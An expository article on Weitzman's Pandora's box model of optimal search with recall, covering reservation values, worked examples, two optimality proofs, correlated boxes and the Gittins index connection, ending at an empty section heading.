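# Optimal search with recall, from Weitzman's Pandora's box rule to correlated discoveries

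## The search problem and its terms

Optimal search with recall is a problem in decision theory and economics. A searcher faces several options whose values she does not know. She can pay a fee to learn the value of any one of them, and she can stop whenever she likes. When she stops, she takes the best option she has found, even if she passed it over earlier. She has to decide which options to inspect, in what order, and when to stop.

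Martin Weitzman gave the problem its standard form in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), where he called the searcher Pandora and her options boxes. According to *The Sequential Search Model* (Ursu, Seiler and Honka, 2023), empirical studies of consumer search now use his model more than any other. In these studies, the boxes are products and the fee is the effort of looking one up. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives the examples of a company interviewing job candidates on site and a student visiting campuses before choosing a university.

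### A research department with two technologies

Weitzman's own example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to produce some commodity. It has two candidates. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega technology costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Since both make the same commodity, the department will end up using one at most. (Weitzman also gives each project a development time and charges interest. Beyhaghi and Cai drop both, which shortens the arithmetic and leaves the best plan unchanged.)

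The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, has a higher average saving (77.5 against 48) and has a far better worst case. If the department could develop only one, alpha would bring it 62.5 on average after costs and omega 28. But it can develop both, and if it starts with alpha, omega is worth trying whatever alpha yields. It therefore always pays for both, and the plan is worth 75. If it starts with omega, it can stop if it finds the 240 and go on to alpha only if omega fails. It ends up with the same technology in either order, but starting with omega avoids alpha's fee of 15 one time in five. That saves 3 on average and raises the plan's value to 78.

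### The ingredients and the objective

In the general model there are n boxes. Box i holds a value Xᵢ, and the searcher initially knows only its probability distribution Fᵢ. She pays an inspection cost cᵢ to open the box, which reveals the value completely. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and must open a box before she can take what is in it.

Recall is the right to return to any box she has already opened and take its value at no extra charge. The fallback, x₀, is what she gets if she takes nothing from the boxes. For the research department, this is the technology it already uses (a saving of zero); for a job seeker, her present job; and for a shopper, buying nothing. The record, M, is the best value found so far, including the fallback. It starts at x₀ and never falls.

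When the searcher stops she collects the record, once. She has by then paid for every box she opened, including the ones that turned out to be useless. Her aim is to make the following as large as possible:

E [ final record − sum of the inspection costs of all opened boxes ]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the boxes might contain. What she chooses is a policy: a complete plan that fixes, for every series of values she might see, whether to stop and, if not, which box to open next. A policy may use an adaptive order, in which the next box depends on the values already seen.

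That freedom makes the set of policies enormous. If each box has just two possible values and we ignore the option of stopping early, two boxes allow 2 plans for the order of inspection, three allow 12, four allow 576 and five allow 1,658,880. Beyhaghi and Cai remark that at first sight it is not clear that the best policy can be written down in a reasonable amount of space.

### The recursive equation

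If the boxes are independent, meaning that the value in one carries no information about the value in another, the searcher's best next step depends only on which boxes are still closed and on the record, the largest value she has found so far. She can't recover the fees she has already paid. The smaller values don't matter because she can take only one value, and she learns nothing about the closed boxes from the opened ones.

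Write V(S, M) for the expected result of searching in the best possible way from now on, when S is the set of closed boxes and M is the record. Leaving out delays and interest, Weitzman's equation is

V(S, M) = max { M, maxᵢ [ −cᵢ + E V(S without i, max(M, Xᵢ)) ] }

with i running over the boxes in S, and with V = M when no closed boxes remain. The first entry in the curly brackets is what she gets by stopping. The second is what she gets by paying for the most promising box and then carrying on as well as possible with one box fewer. The record after that opening is either the old one or the new value, whichever is larger.

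One solves the equation from the end backwards. In the research example, start with the positions in which one technology is left. With only omega left, a record of 55 gives −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55 = 72, and a record of 100 gives 108 by the same sum, so in both positions development beats stopping. With only alpha left and a record of 0, the value is 62.5; with a record of 240 the department stops. Now step back to the beginning, where both are closed:

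V = max { 0, −15 + ½ × 72 + ½ × 108, −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 } = max { 0, 75, 78 } = 78

The third entry is the largest, so omega goes first.

This calculation is quick for two boxes. But it requires V for every set of boxes that might still be closed, at every level the record might reach. Each extra box doubles the number of sets, so ten boxes have 1,024, twenty have more than a million, and thirty have more than a billion. Weitzman called the task one of "unwieldy proportions" unless the boxes are very few. Even if the searcher finished the calculation, the result would be a huge table of instructions that would not show why omega comes before alpha.

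### When all the boxes are alike

Economists first studied an easier case, in which every box has the same distribution and the same cost. The order of opening the boxes then doesn't matter, so the searcher only has to decide when to stop.

George Stigler, in *The Economics of Information* (1961), considered a buyer who visits sellers to find the lowest price. Prices for the same Chevrolet model in Chicago in February 1959 ranged from $2,350 to $2,515, so looking around could save money. In Stigler's simplified example, half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. With two visits the expected lowest price is $2.25, with three $2.125, and with four about $2.06. Each visit saves less than the one before, so the buyer should choose the number of visits beyond which another would save less than it costs. If each visit costs 10 cents, the buyer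 should make three and will spend about $2.43 on average, including the cost of the visits.

This plan's weakness is that the buyer fixes the number of visits in advance. If the first seller asks $2, two more visits cannot help her, but she pays for them anyway. She does better to decide after each price, buying at $2 and continuing at $3, when another visit costs 10 cents and saves her 50 cents on average. With plenty of sellers to try, she makes two visits and spends $2.20 on average, including the cost of the visits.

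John McCall, in *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), worked out this sequential approach for a job seeker who receives one offer per period and knows the distribution of offers. Her best policy is a threshold rule, also called satisficing: she accepts the first offer at or above a fixed level, set where the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain from another offer at a threshold v is (1 − v)²/2. If each offer costs 0.02, gain and cost are equal at v = 0.8, and she sees five offers on average, including the one she accepts. McCall used the model to explain why some people without work do not look for it: their threshold is below what they receive by staying out of the labour market, so search is not worth its cost.

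McCall presented this as an application of known results, which statisticians had derived a decade earlier. Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, credit four papers that appeared almost simultaneously in 1960 and 1961.

In McCall's main model the job seeker loses any offer she refuses. He noted that letting her keep the best one would not alter the analysis, and *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on the theory of optimal stopping, gives a short proof. Assume an unlimited supply of identical boxes, and suppose it is best to continue when the highest value found so far is M. If the next box holds less than M, the highest value and the boxes ahead are unchanged, so it is still best to continue. The searcher therefore never goes back to an old value, and a searcher without recall can follow the same policy and do just as well. If the supply is limited, she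 uses recall only when she has opened every box without reaching the threshold, and then she takes the best value she found.

This implies that shoppers who face interchangeable stores should buy from the last one they visit, unless they have tried them all. *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2009) tests this on American online book purchases from 2002 and 2004. In 90 per cent of the purchases, the buyer visited only one store that day. Among the rest, 38 per cent of buyers went back to a store they had visited earlier, and in 42 per cent of those cases they had not yet tried every store they were known to have used before. The published version (2012) rejects the sequential model with a known price distribution and favours Stigler's model, in which shoppers make a fixed number of visits. It also finds that shoppers' decisions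 to keep searching did not depend on the prices they had found.

Buyers' returns to stores they had already visited are weaker evidence against sequential search than they seem, because the prediction holds only if buyers see all stores as alike. Buyers probably did not see these stores that way. Of the multi-store shoppers who bought from Amazon, 53 per cent had gone back to it, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for the other sellers. Buyers' indifference to prices is harder to reconcile with any model in which they respond to what they find.

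### Why recall matters when boxes differ

Recall matters in a slightly changed version of the research example, where omega still saves 60 when it fails to save 240. The department again develops omega first. If omega saves only 60, the department pays 15 to develop alpha, because an even chance of saving 100 instead of 60 brings an expected gain of 20. If alpha then saves only 55, the department wants to go back to omega, which it can do only with recall. The best plan is worth 80 with recall and 78 without it.

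Suppose there is also a third technology, which can save 50 at most. The department will not spend anything on it when omega already offers 60, so it goes back to omega while a box is still closed. This never happens with identical boxes, because the unopened boxes are always as promising as the opened ones, so a value too low to accept stays too low. When boxes differ, the searcher tends to open the attractive ones early. Her standard falls as the remaining boxes get worse, and a value she was right to pass over at the start can become her best option.

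### Independent and correlated boxes

So far, we have assumed that the options are independent. For a shopper, as Ursu and colleagues put it, this means that inspecting one product gives her information about that product only, which lets her judge each search separately. Options are correlated when seeing the value of one changes beliefs about another.

A company can operate only one oil well and already has one worth 50, its fallback. It may drill on two neighbouring plots. The small plot is worth 10 or 40 and the large plot 0 or 100, with equal probability in each case. Drilling on the large plot costs 20. If the plots' values are independent, the large plot is worth drilling whatever the company finds on the small one, because an even chance of improving on the fallback by 50 is worth 25, which is more than the drilling cost.

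Now suppose both plots lie over the same deposit, so that the large plot is worth 100 exactly when the small one is worth 40. Each plot taken alone has the same distribution as before. But the company should now drill the large plot after finding 40 in the small one, for a certain gain of 30 after costs, and leave it alone after finding 10. In both cases the record is 50 and the large plot is undrilled, so the record and the set of closed boxes no longer determine the best decision, and Weitzman's equation in its simple form no longer applies. If drilling the small plot costs only 3, the company should drill it first, although it would never choose to operate that well. This plan is worth 62, against 55 for going straight to the large plot.

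A searcher who can always go back to an earlier discovery must choose what to inspect and when to stop, and each discovery may also change what she expects from the rest. Weitzman fully solved the case of independent boxes with a rule that needs only one number per box. For correlated boxes, the solution depends on the form of the correlation. Even where a full solution exists, as it does for discoveries along a continuous random path, it can look very different from Weitzman's.

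## The reservation value of a box

Weitzman's rule assigns one number to each box. To find it, suppose the searcher already holds a sure amount z and only that box is still closed. She can stop and keep z, or she can pay the inspection cost c, open the box, and take the larger of z and the value X inside. She should open the box when z is small and stop when it is large enough. The value of z that leaves her indifferent is the box's reservation value, which Weitzman calls its reservation price.

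Opening the box helps her only if X turns out to be above z, and it then brings her an extra X − z. At the point of indifference this gain, averaged over everything the box might hold, equals the cost:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as z rises, so if the cost is positive, exactly one z solves the equation. If we ignore delay and interest for now, the equation for the research department's alpha technology is 15 = ½(100 − z), so z is 70. Alpha's other possible saving, 55, doesn't enter the equation because it is less than 70. For omega, the equation is 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140.

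Weitzman also interprets z as the average result, after costs, of searching optimally through an endless supply of identical boxes. With endless alphas, the department would keep trying until one saved 100. That takes two attempts on average and costs 30, which leaves 70. Endless omegas would take five attempts on average and cost 100, which leaves 140. The same holds for McCall's job seeker, whose threshold is 0.8. The offer she accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and finding it takes an average of five offers and costs 0.1, which leaves 0.8.

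Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, describe the reservation value in financial terms. Suppose an investor pays the 15 for developing alpha and in return receives whatever it saves beyond 70. Half the time the investor gets 30, so on average the deal breaks even. The investor has in effect bought a call option, and z is the strike price at which selling that option exactly covers the cost of inspection.

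### Pandora's rule

Once the searcher has worked out the reservation value of every box, Pandora's rule tells her what to do at each step:

- Selection: if she opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- Stopping: she stops once the record exceeds the reservation value of every closed box, and takes the record.

The record includes the fallback, so she never opens a box whose reservation value is below what she can get without searching. Sato and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Feasible Search Behavior* that any order is optimal among boxes with equal reservation values, and that she may stop or continue if the record equals the highest remaining reservation value.

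She can therefore write down the order before she opens anything. What she finds affects only how far down the list she goes. With thirty boxes she needs thirty numbers, whereas the recursive equation required a value for each of more than a billion sets of closed boxes.

Her standard for stopping is the reservation value of the next box on the list, so it falls as she opens boxes. That is why the department could go back to an omega that saves 60 while the third technology was still undeveloped. A saving of 60 is below alpha's reservation value of 70 but above the third technology's, which must be under 50 because that technology can save at most 50.

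The reservation value is defined by a comparison in which the searcher opens one box and then stops, although in the real problem she may open many more. The next section proves that this short-sighted calculation gives the best policy for the whole search.

### Alpha and omega with delay

In Weitzman's version of the example, alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a period. The department pays for development at the start and then waits for the result.

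Let β be the present value of 1 received when the searcher learns what is in the box. For alpha β is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and for omega it is 1/1.1², or about 0.826. If she stops now, she has z. If she opens the box, she expects −c + βE[max(X, z)]. Setting the two equal, and writing max(X, z) as z + max(X − z, 0), gives Weitzman's general formula:

c = βE[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z

The last term is the interest she loses by waiting to collect the z she already holds. Without delay, β is 1, the term disappears, and the formula is the same as before.

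For alpha, the equation is 15 = 0.909 × ½(100 − z) − 0.091z, which gives a reservation value of 55.8. For omega, it is 20 = 0.826 × 0.2 × (240 − z) − 0.174z, which gives 58.0. Omega's value is slightly higher, so under the rule it is opened first.

A direct calculation gives the same result. Starting with omega is worth 56.3. The department stops if it finds the 240 and otherwise develops alpha, which is then worth 55.5. Starting with alpha is worth 55.9. The department stops if alpha yields 100, since that exceeds omega's reservation value of 58.0. If alpha yields 55, it goes on to develop omega, because continuing is worth 56.0 and stopping is worth 55.

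| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving, before costs and interest | 77.5 | 48 |
| Value if the department can develop only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

Alpha is still far more valuable than omega. The department would lose 36.7 without alpha but only 0.9 without omega. Weitzman argues that because a box can be opened at any time, the only reason to open it now is the chance of finding something good enough to end the search, and omega is better for that.

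For the same reason, rearranging probability below z leaves z unchanged, so a box's bad outcomes don't affect its place in the order. Ignoring delay again, suppose alpha saved nothing when it failed to save 100. Developing alpha alone would then be worth 35 instead of 62.5, but its reservation value would still be 70. Bad outcomes do affect the value of the whole search, because the searcher may have to accept one.

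### Cost, delay and risk

A higher inspection cost lowers the reservation value z, especially for long shots. When inspection involves no delay, each extra unit of cost lowers z by one divided by the probability that the box holds more than z, so z falls by 2 for alpha and 5 for omega. Omega's cost would still have to rise from 20 to more than 34 before opening alpha first would be better.

Delay also lowers the reservation values of long shots the most. Interest and waiting reduce alpha's reservation value from 70 to 55.8, and omega's from 140 to 58.0. If omega took only one period, like alpha, its reservation value would be 86.7. With an endless supply of omega boxes, the searcher would need five attempts on average to succeed, and would wait through the delay each time.

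A small change in the interest rate would reverse the order in Weitzman's example. At 11 per cent, alpha's reservation value is 54.8 and omega's is 54.1, so alpha goes first. Since alpha always saves at least 55, the department then never develops omega.

Greater risk, by contrast, can raise the reservation value. A mean-preserving spread moves probability towards higher and lower values while keeping the average the same. If alpha were certain to save 77.5, its reservation value without delay would be 62.5. With its actual outcomes of 55 and 100, it is 70. If the outcomes were 0 and 155, it would be 125. *Competitive Information Design for Pandora's Box* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a spread never lowers the reservation value. The searcher collects the gain when the value is above z and ignores the box when it is below, so more extreme values can only help her.

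Weitzman wrote that a spread makes z larger, which is slightly too strong. If alpha's 100 became an even chance of 90 or 110, the reservation value would stay at 70, because both outcomes are above 70 and still average 100. A spread raises z only if it changes the average gain over z, which requires putting some probability on each side of z.

The same result applies when inspection reveals only part of a box's value. X is then the searcher's estimate after inspection, and her possible estimates spread more widely the more she learns. Suppose a box costs 20 to inspect and holds 100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. By Sato and Shirakawa's formulas, its reservation value is 5 if inspection tells her nothing and 20 if it tells her everything. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018) shows, using the formula with discounting, that a box's reservation value is highest when inspection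 reveals its contents fully. A seller who discloses more on a product page can therefore move up in a shopper's order of search.

Ding and colleagues prove that when one box's distribution becomes more spread out in this way, the expected result of the whole search never falls. This holds even if a box with a poor average moves to the front of the queue and delays the shopper in reaching better ones. The proof applies to a searcher who, like Weitzman's, cares only about her average result.

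### Success or failure

The formula is simplest for a box that holds a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing. Without delay, c = p(R − z), and so

z = R − c/p

Since 1/p is the average number of attempts needed for one success, c/p is the average cost of a success. The reservation value, R − c/p, also equals (pR − c)/p, the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. If two boxes offer the same positive expected net gain, the searcher should start with the one that is less likely to succeed.

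With two such boxes that cost the same, one can see directly where this ranking comes from. Assume that the searcher stops at the first prize. Opening box 1 first saves her the second fee with probability p₁, and opening box 2 first saves it with probability p₂. If both boxes hold their prizes, the order also decides which prize she takes. Starting with box 1 is therefore better by

c(p₁ − p₂) + p₁p₂(R₁ − R₂)

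Dividing by p₁p₂ shows that this is positive exactly when R₁ − c/p₁ is greater than R₂ − c/p₂.

In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris gave 30 people this kind of choice for 100 rounds each. A risky box held 100 coins with probability 0.25. A safer box held a prize with probability 0.5, and the size of that prize varied between 41 and 99 coins from round to round. Opening either box cost 20 coins. The risky box's reservation value is 20 and the safer box's is its prize minus 40, so the risky box should go first whenever the safer prize is below 60.

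The subjects opened the right box first in 74 per cent of rounds, but always starting with the safer box would have been right about two thirds of the time. They responded to the size of the prize, but they switched boxes at about 67 instead of 60 and did not improve with practice. Ranking the boxes by their average contents does not explain this, since it would have led them to switch at 50. Lykopoulos and colleagues note that a mild taste for risk would fit these choices.

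When every success brings the same prize, R does not affect the ranking, so the searcher should rank the boxes by p/c, the probability of success per unit of cost. Weitzman points out that this is also the known rule for finding a lost object. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman, with search time in place of cost.

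Suppose someone's keys are in the bedroom with probability 0.5, the kitchen with probability 0.3 or the hall with probability 0.2, and these rooms take 10, 3 and 5 minutes to search, respectively. The kitchen has the highest probability per minute, followed by the bedroom and the hall. Searching in that order takes 11 minutes on average. Searching from the most to the least likely room, which puts the bedroom first, takes 12.5 minutes on average.

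Lost keys do not quite fit Weitzman's model, because they can be in only one room. Each empty room makes the others more likely, so the boxes are correlated. The search order stays the same, because an empty kitchen raises the probabilities of the bedroom and the hall by the same factor. The decision to give up can change, however, because a failure can make a closed box more attractive, which never happens with independent boxes. If finding the keys is worth 18 minutes of the searcher's time, the bedroom is not worth searching on its own at the start, since half of 18 is less than the 10 minutes the search takes. Once she has found the kitchen empty, the bedroom's probability rises to 0.71 and it becomes worth searching.

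### Other numbers one might use

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which two more obvious ways of judging boxes go wrong. A searcher has already found 10. Two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. One holds 14 with probability 0.5, the other holds 18 with probability 0.2, and otherwise they are empty.

She should go on, even though each box opened alone, with nothing to fall back on, is worth less than 10 after costs (6 for the first and 2.6 for the second). She keeps the 10 if a box turns out to be empty, so she should judge each box by how much it would add to the 10. After costs, the first adds 1 on average and the second 0.6. If she could open only one box, she should choose the first. Since she can open both, she does better to start with the second. That plan is worth 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with the first.

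The reservation values, 12 and 13, rank the boxes correctly. The expected gain from opening a box depends on the record, and in this example the boxes' ranking by expected gain reverses once the record passes about 11.3. A box's reservation value is the record at which its expected gain falls to zero, so it doesn't depend on what she has found. The loss in this example is small, but Scully and Terenin cite cases in which always opening the box with the largest immediate gain does worse than the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

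A reservation value also differs from the value of the whole search, which depends on the fallback and on every box. In the research example without delay, the search is worth 78, while the reservation values are 70 and 140. The search can't be worth more than the highest reservation value unless the fallback is higher, because a searcher whose record equalled that reservation value would have no reason to continue, and she can't do better by starting with less.

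## Why Pandora's rule is optimal

Weitzman proved that Pandora's rule is optimal by comparing plans that start with different boxes. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues published another proof that also gives the value of the whole search.

One small example will do for both proofs. Box A costs 2 to open and holds 10 or 0. Box B costs 0.5 and holds 6 or 4. Each outcome has probability ½, the boxes are independent and the fallback is 0. A's reservation value is 6 and B's is 5, so under Pandora's rule the searcher opens A, takes the 10 if it is there, and otherwise opens B. Her expected payoff is

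−2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−0.5 + 5) = 5.25

If she starts with B, she can do no better than to accept a 6 and go on to A after a 4. That is worth

−0.5 + ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 4) = 5.0

### Weitzman's proof by induction

Weitzman proves the rule optimal by induction on the number of closed boxes. With one box, the rule follows from the definition of the reservation value. He then assumes that the rule is optimal for any m closed boxes, whatever the record, and shows that it is also optimal for m + 1.

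Let j be the box with the highest reservation value among the m + 1, and suppose the record is at or above zⱼ. If the searcher opened one more box, m boxes would remain, none with a reservation value above her record, and by assumption she would then stop. Her only alternative to stopping now is therefore to open exactly one box. No box is worth opening just before stopping if the record is at or above its reservation value, so she should stop now.

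This step uses independence, which ensures that the m remaining boxes keep the same distributions, and so the same reservation values, whatever she finds in the box she opens. If a discovery could raise the reservation value of a closed box, she might want to keep searching.

If the record is below zⱼ, stopping is a mistake, because she would do better to open j and then stop. The only remaining question is which box to open first.

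Suppose the searcher starts with another box, k, whose reservation value is lower than zⱼ. Opening k leaves m boxes, so by assumption she should then follow Pandora's rule. She stops if k holds at least zⱼ and otherwise opens j.

Weitzman compares this with a plan that starts with j. Let h be the box with the second-highest reservation value, which may be k itself. In this plan, the searcher stops if j holds at least zₕ. Otherwise, she opens k and follows Pandora's rule from then on. This may not be the best plan that starts with j, but it only has to beat the best plan that starts with k.

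When neither j nor k holds as much as zₕ, the searcher opens both under either plan. She is left with the same closed boxes and the same record, so the value of the rest of the search cancels out. Weitzman can therefore compare the two plans without knowing that value. He needs independence again because he multiplies the separate probabilities for j and k to get the probability of each combination of values.

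Without delay, his expression for the difference between the plans implies

(value of starting with j) − (value of starting with k) ≥ P(Xⱼ ≥ zⱼ) × E[max(min(Xₖ, zⱼ) − zₖ, 0)]

where P stands for probability. If opening boxes costs something, each box has some chance of holding more than its reservation value, so the right-hand side is positive.

The right-hand side comes from the cases in which j holds at least zⱼ and would end the search on its own. A searcher who starts with k pays for k needlessly in these cases, unless k also holds at least zⱼ, in which case she stops there and saves the cost of j. Each inspection cost equals the average amount by which the box's value exceeds its reservation value, so we can count starting with k as costing her max(Xₖ − zₖ, 0) and saving her max(Xₖ − zⱼ, 0). Since zₖ is below zⱼ, the cost is larger on average than the saving, and the average difference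 is the expectation in the formula. The cases in which j holds something between zₕ and zⱼ can only add to the advantage of starting with j.

For boxes A and B, the right-hand side is ½ × ½ × (6 − 5) = 0.25, which is the difference between 5.25 and 5.0. For the research department without delay, it is 0.2 × ½ × (100 − 70) = 3, which is the amount the department gains by developing omega first.

Any plan that starts with a box of lower reservation value is therefore worse than some plan that starts with j, so the best plan must start with j. By assumption, it then follows Pandora's rule. So the rule holds for m + 1 boxes and, by induction, for any number. Weitzman notes that this shows only that an optimal plan must follow the rule. But an optimal plan exists, and the rule determines every choice except between ties, which don't affect the result. His proof also covers delays of any length,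 since the expression for the difference then has more terms but none of them is negative.

### Capped values

Weitzman's proof gives the right order without giving the value of the search. Kleinberg and colleagues get both from the arrangement with an investor described earlier, in which the investor pays the inspection cost and receives whatever the box holds above z. Opening the box then costs the searcher nothing, but she can never get more than z out of it. What she can get is the smaller of the actual value and the reservation value:

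K = min(X, z)

Bowers and Waggoner (2024) call this the box's capped value in *Matching with Nested and Bundled Pandora Boxes*. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the covered call value, and Beyhaghi and Cai call it the deferred value. Box A's capped value is 6 or 0, and box B's is 5 or 4.

For any policy and any one box, let O be 1 if the searcher opens the box and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if she takes it and 0 otherwise. The box contributes E[T × X − O × c] to her expected payoff.

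We start with the cost. Since c equals E[max(X − z, 0)], we can write

E[O × c] = E[O × max(X − z, 0)]

This step requires independence. The searcher decides whether to open the box before she sees inside it, based on what she has found elsewhere. If those discoveries are independent of X, then X exceeds z by the same amount on average when she chooses to open the box as it would if she always opened it. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (Belloni, Chen and Wei, 2026), which treats paid requests to AI language models as boxes, proves this step as a separate lemma. In its model, the cost of opening a box may depend on what the box holds, so the step requires independence between boxes but not between a box's value and its own cost.

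Next, split the value into the part up to z and the part above it, so that X = K + max(X − z, 0). Putting this and the new expression for the cost into the box's contribution gives

E[T × X − O × c] = E[T × K] − E[(O − T) × max(X − z, 0)]

The searcher can't take a box she hasn't opened, so O − T is 1 for a box she opens and leaves, and 0 otherwise. If we add up all the boxes and count the fallback at its full value, her expected payoff equals the expected capped value of the option she takes, minus the expected amount above z that she leaves behind in opened boxes. A policy's expected payoff therefore can't exceed the expected capped value of the option it takes.

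A policy earns exactly that much if the searcher never leaves behind a box that she has opened and found to contain more than z. Bowers and Waggoner call a policy "exposed" if she can leave such a box behind. The investor would then lose the money due from that box, so no investor would pay the full inspection cost if she might do that.

A searcher who follows Pandora's rule never passes up a value that exceeds its box's reservation value. Suppose she opens a box and finds such a value. The boxes still closed have reservation values no higher than this box's, so she stops. Her earlier record was also no higher than this box's reservation value, since otherwise she would have stopped before opening it. The value she has just found is therefore the new record, and she takes it.

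The last part of the proof concerns which option she takes. Whatever the policy, the capped value of that option can't be more than the highest one available. So no policy can earn more than

E[max(x₀, K₁, …, Kₙ)]

Pandora's rule reaches this limit because it always leads the searcher to the option with the highest capped value. Belloni and colleagues check this case by case:

- If she takes a box that holds no more than its reservation value, its capped value is equal to the record. The other boxes she has opened hold no more than the record, and the closed boxes have reservation values no higher than the record, so none of them can have a higher capped value. The same is true if she takes the fallback.
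- If she takes a box that holds more than its reservation value z, its capped value is z, and it was the last box she opened. The closed boxes have reservation values no higher than z. The boxes she opened earlier hold no more than z, because she would otherwise have stopped sooner.

These checks hold for each possible set of values, so they would also hold if the boxes were correlated. This proof uses independence only in the step where we replace the cost.

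The oil company with two neighbouring plots shows why that step matters. The large plot has a reservation value of 60, so its capped value is 60 or 0, and with a fallback of 50 the limit is 55. When both plots lie over the same deposit, the company earns 62, more than the limit, because it drills the large plot only when it already knows that the plot is worth 100. The plot's value then exceeds its reservation value by 40, twice the drilling cost.

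The proof does not require the values to be fully independent. Zhang (2026) uses the same three steps in *Nested Search* for boxes on a branching tree, where the values only have to be independent given what the searcher has already learned further up the branch.

### Checking boxes A and B

The four combinations in the example are equally likely. In the last column, the searcher starts with B and stops if it holds 6.

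| A holds | B holds | Capped value of A | Capped value of B | Higher of the two | Payoff starting with A | Payoff starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.0 |

The payoff from starting with A averages 5.25, as does the higher capped value. The two don't match row by row, because the inspection cost equals the amount above z only on average.

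Starting with B loses the searcher 0.25 on average. When A holds 10 and B holds 6, which happens a quarter of the time, she stops at B, whose capped value is 5, and never opens A, whose capped value is 6. She then loses 1 in capped value.

She could also open A after finding the 6. This is just as good as stopping, since A's reservation value is exactly 6, but she loses the 0.25 in a different way. She always ends up with the higher capped value, but when A holds 10 she leaves a 6 in B, which is 1 more than B's reservation value. This also happens a quarter of the time.

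The research department loses in this second way if it starts with alpha. Beyhaghi and Cai calculate the expected highest capped value for the version without delay:

0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × (½ × 70 + ½ × 55) = 78

This is the value of the best plan. Starting with alpha brings in 3 less on average, because one time in ten the department finds 100 in alpha, which is 30 above alpha's reservation value, but gives it up after finding 240 in omega.

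### The value of a search

Capped values make it easy to calculate what a search is worth without going through every possible search order, even when there are many boxes. One replaces each box with its capped value and calculates the average of the highest capped value, as if the searcher could see them all for free.

McCall's job seeker, for example, faces offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, each costing 0.02 to obtain, and her reservation value is 0.8. Suppose that she can collect at most n offers, can go back to any of them, and has a fallback of 0. The expected highest capped value is then

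0.8 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

One offer is worth 0.48, the average offer of 0.5 minus its cost of 0.02. Two are worth 0.63 and ten are worth 0.79. As the number of offers grows, the value approaches the reservation value of 0.8.

Capped values also help economists study markets. A shopper who follows Pandora's rule buys the product with the highest capped value, provided that value exceeds the value of buying nothing. An economist can therefore work out how often she will buy each product without tracing each step of her search. Zhang uses the corresponding result for the branching tree to study demand and the benefit to consumers.

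### The Gittins index

Pandora's rule is a special case of an older result about bandit problems, in which a gambler plays one of several slot machines at a time. Each play brings a payment and may change that machine's state, which determines what it is likely to pay in future, while the other machines stay as they are. The gambler wants the largest total, with later payments discounted. A doctor choosing between new drugs for successive patients has a similar problem, because each result changes the estimate of how well that drug works.

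Gittins and Jones presented a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem in 1972 and published it in 1974. The problem had looked hopeless for a long time. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber retells Peter Whittle's story about an eminent colleague who was asked, when the solution already existed, what he would say if someone had solved the problem. He answered that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

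Their solution gives each machine a number, now called its Gittins index. Weber finds it by comparing the machine with one that pays a known, fixed amount on every play. The index is the fixed amount at which the gambler is indifferent between playing either machine first. According to the Gittins index theorem, he does best by always playing the machine with the highest index. In one of Weber's examples, the doctor should next use the drug with the lower estimated chance of success, because it has had fewer trials and there is more to learn about it.

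Scully and Terenin state the theorem in a form that also covers boxes. They replace the machines with independent Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. At each step the decision-maker advances one chain and receives a payment or pays a cost. A box is a chain with three states: closed, open and taken. The first move costs c and reveals X, and the second pays X and ends the whole problem.

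The index of a chain is again the sure amount that leaves the decision-maker indifferent between keeping it and moving the chain forward. This is the reservation value z for a closed box and X for an open one, since nothing about an open box is uncertain. Moving the chain with the highest index therefore covers both parts of Pandora's rule. While some closed box has an index above the record, the searcher opens the one with the highest index. Once the record is the highest index, she takes it and stops.

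Weitzman does not cite Gittins. In *A more general Pandora's rule?*, Olszewski and Weber (2015) report that Chade and Smith had noticed the connection between Pandora's rule and the Gittins index without explaining it. Olszewski and Weber explain it, and prove Pandora's rule by applying the Gittins index theorem to a problem that ends as soon as one process reaches its target. Other mathematicians had likened such problems to golf with several balls, where the player chooses which ball to hit next and finishes when any ball goes into the hole.

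The connection also works with delay. Weber treats a box as a machine that costs c on the first play and pays (1 − β)X on every later one, where β is the value today of 1 received one play later. If the searcher keeps playing an open box for ever, its payments are worth X in total, so this is the same as taking it. The index of a closed box, expressed as a lump sum, then satisfies

z = −c + βE[max(X, z)]

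This is Weitzman's formula for the case in which every box takes one period to open.

### From prevailing charges to capped values

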